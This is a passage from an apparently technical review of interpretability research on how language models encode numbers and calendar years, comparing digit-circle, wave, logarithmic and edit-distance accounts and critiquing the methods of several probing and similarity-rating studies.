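Another of their experiments is evidence against the model representing a number as a single value. In Mistral-7B, they replaced the hidden state at one digit of an addition problem with the one from a run where the first number was 9999. Replacing the state at the 6 in 5678 + 1234 gave 7212, the correct answer to 5978 + 1234. A probe at that position could read the value of all the digits so far, but replacing the state changed the sum as if only that digit had changed.

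### Separate digits

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, built a description around this kind of result. They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B each number from 1 to 2,000 and trained a separate probe for each digit. The probe places the ten possible digits at equal steps around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, so that 9 is next to 0. A digit t has the position

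(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)).

On numbers they weren't trained on, the probes recovered every base-10 digit correctly 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral, averaged over all but the first few layers. In most other bases, accuracy was at most about 20%. The Llama result is more surprising because its tokeniser gives every number up to 999 its own token, so the input doesn't show that 482 consists of the digits 4, 8 and 2.

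Levy and Geva tried to read the whole number from a single circle of 2,000 steps and succeeded less than 1% of the time. They took this as evidence against a representation of value. But the test requires an exact answer from an evenly spaced circle. Even a very clear logarithmic line would fail it, because 1,900 and 1,901 are more than a thousand times closer together on that line than 1 and 2. The result rules out an exact, evenly spaced code for the whole number, but the two spacing studies don't claim to have found one.

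Llama's errors are harder to reconcile with a logarithmic line. Levy and Geva asked it which of two numbers was larger, using pairs up to 999 that differed in only one digit. It was wrong 6% of the time when the units differed, 3% for the tens and 8% for the hundreds. If the model compared positions on a noisy line, it should make far more errors on pairs such as 121 and 122 than on 121 and 821. When it added several numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last.

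Levy and Geva also changed the hidden state directly. In prompts such as "375 + 0 =", they rotated one digit's circle by half a turn, which should change the digit by five. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and a close one in about half. This is far better than chance, which they put at 0.1%, but most attempts still missed the exact number. They acknowledge that hidden states may hold several representations of the same number.

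### Waves

More recent work generalises the circles by giving each number a position on several waves with different periods, instead of on one circle per digit. A wave with period T contributes sin(2πn/T) and cos(2πn/T) for the number n. Short waves separate neighbouring numbers and long ones give the rough size, much as the minute and hour hands of a clock give the time. With enough waves, every number has a unique combination of positions.

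In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025), Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues tested this idea on token embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token before its first layer. They used models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families, which have a single token for each whole number from 0 to 999. In almost every model, a probe based on waves was nearly perfect at identifying numbers it had not been trained on. It consistently outperformed linear and logarithmic probes and one based on binary digits.

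The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little sign of waves. Its error rate on additions is still only 0.05%, so a model doesn't seem to need the wave pattern to do arithmetic. The pattern does appear to matter in a smaller model, Llama 3 1B, where the probe misread only four numbers (0, 4, 977 and 999). When Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted these four embeddings to fit the pattern of the rest, the error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

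The comparison with linear and logarithmic probes is a somewhat unfair test of whether the embeddings contain a number line, because it counted a probe's answer as correct only if it rounded to the right integer. Near 999, a logarithmic probe would need to be accurate to about one part in two thousand. A little noise could make it fail even if the embeddings had a strong logarithmic trend.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended the work to hidden states in natural text about time, arithmetic, medicine and cooking. In six models from three families, wave-based probes identified the number more than 80% of the time at almost every layer, compared with 0.1% for guessing. A probe trained on one middle layer of Llama 3.2 1B usually worked on the others too. The embeddings of all eight models they compared had the same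 63 strongest frequencies. They conclude that language models represent numbers mainly as waves.

This seems well supported for exact identity but is less clear for spacing, because the probes can use very long waves. Between 0 and 999, a wave with a period of several thousand only rises or falls, so a combination of long waves can approximate a smooth compressed line. Such a probe can therefore succeed on hidden states that also contain logarithmic magnitude.

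Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, broke number embeddings down into waves and found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, from GPT-2 to Llama 4 and even simple word vectors. The same peaks appeared in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others. This is another reason to be careful, because an embedding that reflected only how common each number is would have a peak at period 10, but we couldn't use it to tell a number ending in 3 from one ending in 7.

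To separate the two cases, Fu and colleagues trained small language models on normal and altered text and tried to read each number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer (the standard design for language models) scored 85 after training on normal text. They then replaced every number in the text with a random draw that preserved the overall frequencies. The peaks remained, but the score fell to chance. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored near chance even with normal text, although its peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

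A peak in the spectrum is therefore weak evidence for a usable code. This criticism doesn't affect the main results of Kadlčík and colleagues or of Štefánik and colleagues, whose probes identified numbers left out of their training data. It does bear on the claim that frequency explains the spacing, because the evidence here shows that frequency affects embeddings. But that effect repeats every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, while compression is a change in spacing that continues from one end of the number line to the other.

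### Size mixed with spelling

Two numbers can look alike as strings of characters without being close in value. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of integers from 0 to 999. They then tried to predict the ratings from two measures. One was edit distance, the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one string into the other. The other was based on the difference between the numbers' logarithms, and amounts to the smaller number divided by the larger.

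Together, the two measures explained 73% of the variation in the ratings on average. The logarithmic measure alone explained 61%, and edit distance alone explained 21%. When Marjieh and colleagues replaced the logarithmic measure with the plain difference between the numbers, the combined figure dropped to 57%. This supports logarithmic over linear spacing, and the ratings cover every integer in the range, unlike Cacioli's list. But the ratings are answers to a question, and a model could give the same answers even if its hidden states spaced the numbers differently.

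The mixture varied widely between models. For Llama-3.1-70B, the logarithmic measure explained 78% and edit distance 11%, compared with 43% and 36% for GPT-4o. Labelling the numbers as integers in the prompt increased the influence of the logarithmic measure, and labelling them as strings increased that of edit distance, but neither label completely removed the other influence.

Marjieh and colleagues found something similar inside Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a linear probe to predict the logarithmic measure from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The probe's output correlated at 0.92 with that measure and at 0.39 with edit distance. Some correlation with edit distance is expected, because numbers close in value often share digits. But the output also showed the stripes typical of edit distance, with pairs such as 150 and 250 more similar than their values would justify. When asked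 questions such as whether 685 or 791 is closer to 785, the same model wrongly chose the number with more matching digits 37% of the time. GPT-4o almost never made this mistake.

### What a logarithmic curve can reconcile

Cacioli argues that the conflict between logarithmic and linear accounts comes from differences in method. A smooth logarithmic curve is almost straight over a short stretch, so a linear probe can recover values from it. On this view, the spacing is logarithmic, as AlQuabeh and colleagues argue, even though a linear probe works, as Zhu and colleagues report.

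The two results are compatible, but the explanation misses the simplest reason, which is that Zhu and colleagues trained their probes to predict logarithms. Logarithmic spacing would suit such probes best. A logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short ranges, but that could not have helped much over such a wide one. A straight-line fit to logarithmic positions explains about 99% of the variation in the numbers themselves from 100 to 200, but only about 30% for numbers of two to ten digits, with equally many of each length.

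The argument is also irrelevant to digits, waves or spelling. The next table shows the distances each description would predict if it were complete, scaled so that the distance between 1 and 2 is 1 in every column. The figures for waves assume five waves of equal strength, with periods 2, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000.

| Pair | Linear | Logarithmic | Digit circles | Waves | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
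| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 and 200 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 1 and 100 | 99 | 6.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 100 and 101 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cacioli's data include the first three pairs, which is enough to reject some of these descriptions as complete accounts of the models he tested. Linear spacing does not match his results for 100 and 200. Digit circles and waves do not match his results for 1 and 100, because they place these numbers hardly farther apart than 1 and 2. Digit circles also put 1 farther from 9 than from 100. Rank correlations above 0.9 with logarithmic distance would be very unlikely if hidden states contained only digits or only these waves.

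But a hidden state has thousands of components, and it can hold a number's size along some directions and its digits along others. If the directions are perpendicular, the squared distances add up. Suppose that a model has a logarithmic line and a set of digit circles, and that the two contribute equally to the distance between 1 and 2. Distant pairs would still look roughly logarithmic, with 1 and 100 almost five times as far apart as 1 and 2. But in the full space, the compression of consecutive integers would nearly disappear, because the distance between 100 and 101 would be 71% of the distance between 1 and 2, compared with about 1% on the logarithmic line alone.

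Neither spacing study can rule out Levy and Geva's account. AlQuabeh and colleagues average over groups of numbers, and Cacioli's list has no consecutive integers above 10. Cacioli planned to search for periodic patterns in what the logarithm left unexplained if the fit was very poor, but it never was, so he didn't run the search. It would probably have found little, because so many of his numbers end in zero. His digit control doesn't rule out the account either, because it measures how many digits a number has, while the account concerns which digits they are.

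There is therefore good evidence that these models contain a component that tracks an integer's size and compresses large values, roughly as a logarithm does. The evidence that large neighbouring integers have nearly identical hidden states is much weaker, and the high accuracy of the digit and wave probes suggests that they often don't.

Comparing the distances between 7 and 8, 107 and 108, and 907 and 908 could separate the components fairly simply. Each pair differs by one and changes the last digit in the same way, so digit circles, waves and edit distance should each contribute the same amount to all three distances. If the distance still shrinks as the numbers grow, the cause is more likely to be their size or their frequency, since 7 and 8 are far more common in text than 907 and 908.

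## Birth years and calendar years: results that point in opposite directions

Years test the frequency claim better than integers do, because numerical size alone should barely affect the spacing of years within the last few centuries.

Two studies of how models space years reached opposite results. AlQuabeh and colleagues found that the gaps between birth years shrink towards the present, as the frequency claim predicts. Li and colleagues found that several models separate calendar years most clearly near the present.

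### Birth years that a model recalls

AlQuabeh and colleagues took celebrities with their birth years, and cities and countries with their populations, from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They used about 1,000 entities per task. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B for the exact birth year or population, discarded wrong and non-numerical answers, and read the hidden state at the question mark in every layer. They then fitted a PLS line and reported the layer where it predicted the answers best.

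For birth years in Llama-3.1-8B, this was layer 29, close to the output. Positions on the line had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the true order. The scaling rate index was 0.50, so each gap was about half as large as the one before it.

An ordering score of 0.84 is fairly coarse. Sorting people into three equal groups by birth year and shuffling them within each group would give 0.89, and using two groups would give 0.75. A line could therefore reach 0.84 by separating early births from late ones, with little ordering inside each group. The score doesn't show that the line separates people born in 1950 from those born in 1960, let alone those born in 1951.

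In Llama-3.2-1B, the rank correlation for birth years was 0.03, so there was no number line to measure. AlQuabeh and colleagues attribute this to the early birth years, whose hidden states show little structure. The result is still surprising, because PLS chooses its direction to covary with the true years. A few people with very early birth years might account for most of that covariance while the rest are out of order.

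Populations were poorly ordered in both models, with rank correlations of 0.63 and 0.62. AlQuabeh and colleagues suggest that texts give different or rounded figures for the same place, and they treat the index for this task as unreliable. The evidence for compressed recent birth years therefore comes from one index for one model.

### What an index of 0.50 means

The index uses only three gaps between four groups of people, so very different patterns can produce the same value. Gaps of 100, 50 and 25 give 0.50, and so do gaps of 100, 30 and 42, where the gap nearest the present is larger than the one before it.

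It is also unclear how the groups were formed. A footnote describes "four equally sized groups, ranging from the minimum to the maximum answers". This could mean that each group covers the same number of years or that each contains the same number of people, and the two readings lead to opposite conclusions.

Splitting a sample into groups with equal numbers of people can make evenly spaced years look compressed if the sample becomes denser towards the present, as a list of celebrities plausibly does. For example, invented group centres of 1800, 1900, 1950 and 1975 would be 100, 50 and 25 years apart on an even line, which gives an index of exactly 0.5. The reported value would then reflect the birth years in the sample rather than compression by the model.

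The table gives the index for three exact lines under both readings. The last line has the shape Li and colleagues propose for calendar years, with recent years spaced farther apart.

| Position on the line | Equal spans, 1800 to 2000 | Equal numbers of people, invented centres |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Logarithm of the year | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Logarithm of the distance from 2025 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

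With equal numbers of people, even a line that expands recent years gives an index below 1. With equal spans, an index of 0.50 would indicate strong compression if the sample covers only the last few centuries. If the sample reached back to the first century, a logarithm of the year would also give about 0.5.

The population task suggests that the groups had equal numbers of members. If the sample included India or China, four equal spans would each cover about 350 million people, and the middle two would be empty because no country has a population between about 350 million and 1.4 billion. That would leave no gaps to fit. The population index for Llama-3.1-8B, 2.48, is also easier to explain if the groups were equal in size. A few places are so much larger than the rest that any line closer to linear than to logarithmic in population could then give an index well above 1. With equal spans,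 the same index would mean that the line expands large populations even relative to their true size. This is only indirect evidence, given how poorly ordered the populations were.

PLS adds a further problem, because AlQuabeh and colleagues warn that it distorts spacing but report no other method for birth years. In the invented sample, the average birth year is about 1906, so people in the four groups would have weights of about −106, −6, +44 and +69. The PLS direction would mostly contrast the earliest quarter with people born since the middle of the twentieth century, and the group around 1900 would have almost no influence. Anything that sets older figures apart, such as their occupations or the spelling of their names, could widen the first gap relative to the later ones.

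The study also doesn't test the link to frequency, because it doesn't measure how often any birth year occurs in the training text. For integers, Awad and colleagues counted how often each value from 0 to 10,000 occurs in four training corpora. A comparable test for birth years would require counting how often the training text mentions people born in each year, or at least how often it says that someone was born that year.

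### Dates of historical figures

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) had already recovered dates from people's names. Gurnee and Tegmark collected the names of 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, ran each name through Llama-2 models, and trained linear probes to predict the year of death from the hidden state at the name's last token. On people left out of the probes' training data, the probes explained 79% of the variation in year of death for the 7B model and 84% for the 70B model. Small neural networks used in place of the linear probes did about as well.

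They took this as strong evidence that models represent time linearly, or at least that a linear probe can decode it. But a linear probe can succeed even when the spacing is very uneven, as the five-number example showed, so this early result can't settle how models space years.

Gurnee and Tegmark kept at most 350 people from each decade, which stops the twentieth century from dominating the sample. AlQuabeh and colleagues describe no such limit. Gurnee and Tegmark also trained probes on a few principal components and found that recovering the order of the dates took fewer components than recovering the dates themselves. They suggest that the probe needs the extra components to convert the model's own coordinates into calendar years. The finding would fit years that are in order but unevenly spaced. It is weak evidence, though, because order is also easier to recover than exact dates when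 the hidden states are noisy.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) reanalysed the same people and found that the probes mostly sort them into centuries. The dates span nearly 2,800 years, so a predictor given only the correct century would explain more than 99% of the variation. Within a century, Llama-2-7B's predictions correlated with the true dates at only 0.12, and half were off by more than 95 years.

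If the timeline is continuous, a probe should also be able to predict dates in a period it was not trained on. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out one century at a time, the error barely increased. Barenholtz left out larger blocks, each containing a fifth of the people, and the probe on Llama-2-7B then explained only 19% of the variation. The hidden states seem to let a probe interpolate across a missing century, but much less well across larger blocks.

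Barenholtz also tried to predict the dates without a language model. He used static word vectors, which give each word or Wikipedia article one fixed vector based on the words that appear around it. The average of the vectors for the words in a name explained 42% to 57% of the variation. Vectors for whole Wikipedia articles explained 80%, compared with 82% for Llama-2-7B on the same people. A person's approximate date can therefore be predicted from the words that appear around their name in text.

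This could also explain the crowded birth years. Many people born in the later twentieth century appear in texts about film, television, pop music and professional sport. The model's hidden states for these people might be similar because of this shared vocabulary, however frequent their birth years are. But the analogy is imperfect, because Barenholtz read the hidden state after a bare name, whereas AlQuabeh and colleagues asked the model for the birth year and kept only the people for whom it answered correctly. The hidden states in the second study therefore probably contained more precise dates.

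A linear probe can sometimes separate recent dates well. Gurnee and Tegmark also tested headlines that the *New York Times* published between 2010 and 2020. In Llama-2-70B, a linear probe explained 75% of the variation in publication date within that period. A headline contains clues, such as the names of politicians, that a celebrity's name doesn't.

### Ratings of calendar years

Li and colleagues gave models two years in the prompt and asked them to rate the years' similarity from 0 to 1, adapting a method Marjieh and colleagues had used for integers. They used every pair of years from 1525 to 2524, about a million ratings for each model, and repeated the task with the word "number" in place of "year". The 12 models were GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-flash, six sizes of Qwen2.5 and four Llama 3 models.

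They converted each rating into a distance by subtracting it from 1 and tested how well three formulas predicted it. One was the difference between the logarithms of the years, and another was edit distance. The third measures both years from a reference year R. For years i and j on the same side of R, the distance is

|log|R − i| − log|R − j||.

For years on opposite sides of R, the formula adds the two logarithms instead of subtracting them. Li and colleagues set R to 2025. The table shows some distances calculated with natural logarithms.

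| Pair | Years apart | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1525 and 1535 | 10 | 0.02 |
| 1915 and 1925 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 2005 and 2015 | 10 | 0.69 |
| 2015 and 2035 | 20 | 4.6 |
| 2024 and 2026 | 2 | 0 |
| 1925 and 2125 | 200 | 9.2 |

Among years on the same side of 2025, the formula spreads out those near the present, as intended. But it puts 2024 and 2026 in the same place, and it has no value for 2025 itself because zero has no logarithm.

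The next table gives the share of the variation in the ratings that each formula explained. It omits the two smallest Llama models, for which every formula explained almost none of the variation on the year task.

| Model | Years: logarithm | Years: edit distance | Years: reference 2025 | Numbers: logarithm | Numbers: reference 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 42% | 58% | 76% | 59% |
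| Llama-3.1-70B | 49% | 44% | 58% | 71% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 23% | 16% | 22% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1% | 3% | 4% | 54% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 44% | 42% | 79% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 54% | 47% | 63% | 79% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 40% | 43% | 43% | 62% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28% | 30% | 31% | 54% | 33% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 48% | 37% | 45% | 71% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 40% | 54% | 63% | 65% |

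Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have a reference point near the present and compress years logarithmically with distance from it. The reference formula fits the year ratings best in six of the 12 models, although in Qwen2.5-3B it explains almost nothing. It beats the plain logarithm by at most about nine percentage points.

The fit is weaker evidence for logarithmic compression than it appears. The range runs from 1525 to 2524, so its midpoint is almost exactly 2025, the reference year. Across all pairs in this range, about 94% of the variation in the formula's distances comes from whether the two years lie on the same side of 2025, and the logarithmic part contributes very little. If a model spaced years perfectly evenly, so that its ratings depended only on the number of years between two dates, the formula would still explain about 69% of the variation in those ratings, more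 than it explains for any of the 12 models.

The control task shows the same weakness. The reference formula predicted ratings of plain numbers better than ratings of years in seven of the ten models in the table, even though 2025 has no special meaning for numbers. The change in fit between tasks is more informative. In Llama-3.1-70B, the plain logarithm's fit fell from 71% for numbers to 49% for years, while the reference formula's fit rose from 49% to 58%. Something besides numerical distance affects how this model rates years, and a division between past and future would produce such a change.

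Li and colleagues did not try other values of R. In the published version, they explain that fitting R generally gave uninterpretable results, because a model's representation of a year mixes time with other properties. They fixed R to compare the models on equal terms.

### Where models separate years most clearly

Li and colleagues also ran a simpler analysis without the formula. They moved a five-year window through the table of ratings and looked for the place where neighbouring years were least similar. This place was fairly clear for five models.

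| Model | Year of greatest separation |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2010 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 2011 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2012 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2020 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 |

This is the best evidence in the study that recent years are expanded. Each prompt contains only two years, so the model cannot tell that 2025 is in the middle of the range. Spelling can't easily explain the result either. All four digits change from 1999 to 2000, so a model that relied on spelling should separate years most at the turn of the millennium. Spelling could still shift the exact year, for instance because 2009 and 2010 differ in two digits and 2010 and 2011 in only one. Li and colleagues also warn that other properties of the years affect these estimates. The remaining seven models had no clear reference year.

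The reference year may come from the training text. Van Adrichem and colleagues built simple models from counts of words and years in OLMo2's training data. The verb tenses these models predicted after each year matched OLMo2's better than a random baseline did. The year at which OLMo2 switches from past to future tense therefore seems to depend partly on how people write about each year. If this also holds for the models that Li and colleagues tested, their reference year may reflect which years people wrote about in the training text and how, without requiring an internal estimate of today's date.

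### Neurons, hidden states and embeddings

For each of the ten open models, Li and colleagues also averaged the activations of the 1,000 neurons that responded most strongly to the label "Year:" relative to "Number:". In several models, especially large ones, the average was lowest at a particular year and rose for years before and after it. They then fitted the activations to the logarithm of the distance from 2025, separately for past and future years. In layer 71 of Qwen2.5-72B, this fit explained 76% of the variation for past years.

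On such a curve, the activation changes about ten times as much between 2014 and 2015 as between 1914 and 1915. The neurons weren't chosen for this shape, which makes the result more convincing, although Li and colleagues highlight the layer with the best fit in each model. The average activation can't serve as a number line, because it is about the same for years equally far before and after the minimum. It indicates roughly how far a year is from the present, but other parts of the hidden state would have to indicate whether the year is in the past or the future.

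The researchers then trained linear probes to predict each of the three distances from the hidden state at the end of the rating prompt. In the Qwen models, the plain logarithm was easiest to recover in early layers and the reference distance in late ones. In the two larger Llama models, both were about equally easy to recover by the final layers. Li and colleagues interpret this as the models gradually building a sense of time from numbers. The late-layer results may have a simpler explanation. At the end of the prompt, the model is about to give its rating, so the hidden state should reflect that rating, and a probe should recover whichever distance best predicts the rating.

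Finally, they examined three embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Gemini-embedding-001. These models turn a text into a single vector for purposes such as search. In all three, years in the distant past and the distant future formed dense clusters, and future years were especially similar to one another. The reference formula explained 64% of the variation in cosine distance for the Qwen model, 57% for the OpenAI model and 52% for the Gemini model, where edit distance explained slightly more.

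The plots of these clusters may mislead. Li and colleagues drew them with multidimensional scaling, which places points on a plane so that their distances match the original ones as closely as possible. Like PCA, this method can crowd both ends of a range together when the vectors follow a curve, and here the ends are the distant past and the distant future. The high similarity among future years is less likely to be an artifact of the method, because the researchers also found it in the similarities before plotting, and a symmetrical distortion would affect the past just as much.

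Li and colleagues suggest that future years resemble one another because the training text describes few distinct events in them. They present the embeddings as evidence that time is structured unevenly in the text itself. But embedding models are also trained networks, so they may add structure of their own. Their vectors also don't show how often a year occurs.

If the suggestion about future years is correct, models compress rare years because they have little information to distinguish them, whereas the frequency claim predicts that rare years would be spread further apart.

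### Which differences could explain the conflict

The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | AlQuabeh and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the year | Recalled from a person's name | Written in the prompt |
| Main measurement | Gaps on a PLS line through hidden states | Similarity ratings |
| Years | Birth years in a sample of celebrities | Every year from 1525 to 2524 |
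| Models with a usable result | One | Five with a clear reference year |
| Reported gaps towards the present | Shrink | Grow |

The choice of model explains little, because both studies used Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues used the version trained to follow instructions. AlQuabeh and colleagues call the model Llama-3.1-8B in their main text but label some of their plots "instruct". The evidence about this model is weak in both studies. Its index of 0.50 for birth years comes from only three gaps. In the ratings, the reference formula beats the plain logarithm by only three percentage points, and there is no clear reference year. Both studies also tested Llama-3.2-1B, and neither found a usable pattern for years in it. The conflict is therefore mostly between Llama-3.1-8B on birth years and other, often larger, models on calendar years.

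The results may disagree partly because some come from hidden states and others from stated ratings. When asked for a rating, the model may treat "similar" as meaning that two years belong to the same period. This can't be the whole explanation, because the neurons Li and colleagues studied also respond most sharply to changes near the present, and their activations don't depend on any rating.

Li and colleagues included five centuries of future years and AlQuabeh and colleagues included none, so only Li's models had to separate past from future. This difference matters less than it might seem, because under the reference formula the gaps should grow towards 2025 even among past years. For equal spans between 1800 and 2000, the index would be 1.6. The two studies also get their strongest results from different periods. The years that models separated best in the ratings, 2010 to 2024, are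 too recent for the births of most celebrities. For the twentieth century, where the samples overlap most, the evidence of expansion depends on fitted curves.

The results could point in opposite directions because the model has to recall a birth year, whereas a calendar year is written in its input. The hidden state for "1985" may differ from the one for "1986" because texts associate different events with each year. Two actors born in those years may have nearly identical hidden states because texts describe them in similar ways. More text about recent years could then make those years easier to separate without doing the same for people born in them. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it.

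On present evidence, the birth-year result more likely comes from how researchers grouped and projected the sample. An even line can produce an index of exactly 0.5, the population task is weak evidence for groups with equal numbers of members, and PLS could exaggerate the contrast with early births. The evidence that recent calendar years are expanded also has weaknesses, but the ratings of neighbouring years and the neuron activations support that expansion without relying on a PLS line or on how researchers group the years.

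An experiment with Llama-3.1-8B could test this by using the same years for both tasks. Researchers could choose equal numbers of people born in each decade from 1800 to 2000, ask the model for their birth years, and compare the hidden states with those for the same years written in a prompt. They would need to measure distances in the full space as well as on a line. If recent years were compressed only when the model recalled them, the source of the year would explain the conflict, and anyone explaining the spacing by frequency would need to specify whether they mean mentions of the year or texts about the people born in it. If the balanced sample showed no compression, the main evidence for crowded birth years would no longer hold.

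## Why training frequency should affect spacing

Frequency could push common values apart or squeeze them together, and the theory of efficient coding predicts that it pushes them apart. Attneave and Barlow introduced the theory more than seventy years ago, using information theory to describe the best possible neural code (*Bayesian efficient coding*).

### From frequency to spacing

The derivation in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* makes three assumptions. First, a model represents each number n by a position φ(n) on a line from 0 to 1. Second, reading a position off the line adds the same amount of noise, σ, everywhere. Third, training rewards telling n apart from other numbers in proportion to p(n), n's share of all number mentions.

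The line has a fixed length, so widening one gap means narrowing another. The best arrangement follows in four steps, where g(n) is the gap just below n.

1. The number of distinguishable positions within a gap is proportional to g(n)/σ.
2. The quantity to maximise is Σ p(n)·log(g(n)/σ). The logarithm gives diminishing returns, since each further doubling of a gap adds the same amount to the score.
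3. Adding a little length to a gap raises the score by p(n)/g(n) per unit of length. If this figure were higher for one gap than for another, moving length between them would help. In the best arrangement it is therefore the same for every gap.
4. The gaps and the frequencies both add up to 1, so g(n) = p(n).

Spacing is therefore proportional to frequency, and a number's position is its cumulative frequency, the share of number mentions that are of that number or a smaller one.

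To see why, suppose there are only two gaps and one matters three times as often as the other, so their frequencies are 0.75 and 0.25. Equal gaps score −0.69 (using natural logarithms and ignoring the noise). Giving the common gap 90% of the line scores only slightly better, at −0.65, because the rare gap becomes very narrow. Splitting the line 75% to 25% gives the best possible score, −0.56.

If the frequency of n is proportional to 1/n, the gap at 10 is ten times the gap at 100. Each number's position is then the sum of the gaps up to it, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which grows almost exactly as the logarithm of n. Weber's law follows, because the difference between two numbers has to grow in proportion to their size to keep them the same distance apart on the line.

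### Predictions for integers and years

In real text, the frequency of an integer n falls a little more slowly than 1/n. If frequency is proportional to n^−a, where a is the corpus exponent, the gaps between neighboring integers shrink as n^−a and position grows as n^(1−a). The Stevens exponent should therefore be 1 − a.

Cacioli measured a corpus exponent of 0.77, so the gap at 10 should be about six times the gap at 100, and the Stevens exponent should be about 0.23. In his models it was about 0.01. The table compares the distances these two Stevens exponents give, with the distance from 1 to 2 set to 1.

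| Pair | Predicted, exponent 0.23 | Measured, exponent 0.01 | Linear line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 1.7 | 1.02 | 10 |
| 100 and 200 | 2.8 | 1.05 | 100 |
| 500 and 1,000 | 4.1 | 1.06 | 500 |

The theory correctly predicts that the models compress large integers, and it accounts for most of the compression, but not all of it. AlQuabeh and colleagues also found more compression than the theory predicts. For groups at powers of ten, the theory predicts a scaling rate index of about 1.7, and all six of their PCA values are lower.

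Cacioli does not regard the mismatch as a problem. He cites a theory of neural populations by Ganguli and Simoncelli (2014), which he says gives approximately logarithmic compression for any corpus exponent from 0.5 to 1.5. Under the simpler derivation above, that range is too wide. A corpus exponent of 0.5 gives a square-root line, on which 100 and 200 are ten times as far apart as 1 and 2. With an exponent of 1.5, 100 and 200 are a tenth as far apart as 1 and 2.

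He also suggests two reasons why the compression is stronger than in human perception. Models have no metabolic limits, which would loosen the limit on the code, but they have to fit numbers into a space that also holds everything else they represent, which would tighten it. Neither would change the shape of the line in this derivation, because σ drops out of the result. More noise means fewer distinguishable numbers, but the best gaps stay the same.

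For years, the theory predicts the opposite direction from the birth-year claim. If 1990 is ten times as frequent as 1890, the gap at 1990 should be ten times as wide. If frequency rises steadily at that rate, and the four groups of people in the study by AlQuabeh and colleagues covered 50 years each, the index would be about 3.2. If the groups contained equal numbers of people, and the sample matched the training text, the index would be 1, because cumulative frequency spaces such groups evenly. The reported index of 0.50 is below both values. Li and colleagues found that recent calendar years are spaced more widely, which is the predicted direction if the training text mentions those years more often than earlier ones.

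### How the objective changes the prediction

Spacing is exactly proportional to frequency because the score uses a logarithm. *Bayesian efficient coding* treats the measure of coding quality as a choice, and the measure doesn't have to come from information theory. Other choices make spacing proportional to a different power of frequency.

Suppose the goal is to minimise the average squared error in the number read off the line. The error at n is roughly σ/g(n), so the best code minimises Σ p(n)/g(n)². The same reasoning about moving length between gaps now gives spacing proportional to the cube root of frequency. The table repeats the calculation for other objectives, using the corpus exponent of 0.77 and years whose frequencies differ by a factor of ten.

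| Objective | Spacing proportional to | Gap at 10 compared with gap at 100 | Stevens exponent | Gap at 1990 compared with 1890 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of distinguishable positions | p | 5.9 times | 0.23 | 10 times |
| Average absolute error | p^(1/2) | 2.4 times | 0.61 | 3.2 times |
| Average squared error | p^(1/3) | 1.8 times | 0.74 | 2.2 times |
| Average squared relative error | (p/n²)^(1/3) | 8.4 times | 0.08 | 2.1 times |

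Minimising absolute or squared error worsens the mismatch for integers. Frequency alone could explain the measured exponent only if spacing grew as frequency to the power 1.28.

An objective based on relative error comes much closer. Being off by 10 at 100 then counts the same as being off by 1 at 10, which seems reasonable for quantities. But much of the compression then comes from the size of the numbers, since the Stevens exponent would be 0.33 even if every integer were equally common. A nearly logarithmic line for integers is therefore weak evidence that frequency shaped it.

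No objective in this family supports the birth-year claim. As long as widening a gap has diminishing returns and errors are about equally bad at neighbouring values, a more common value should get a wider gap. The choice of objective changes only how much wider.

### Whether a language model meets the assumptions

The assumption that numbers lie on a short, bounded line is the hardest to defend. A hidden state in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 components, and in a space with that many dimensions, up to 4,097 points can all be the same distance from one another. The integers from 1 to 1,000 could therefore all be equally far apart, and the model could widen one gap without narrowing another. A trade-off arises only if the model confines numbers to a few directions. Cacioli's suggestion about shared space gives a possible reason for this, since the same space must also hold thousands of other features,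 but he did not test it.

Noise in a model has to mean variation across contexts. Cacioli later measured this variation and found that it fell as numbers grew, so the noise isn't constant. Under the logarithmic score, the best spacing is still proportional to frequency, because noise that differs from number to number only adds a term, −log σ, that doesn't depend on the gaps. Resolution, however, is no longer proportional to frequency.

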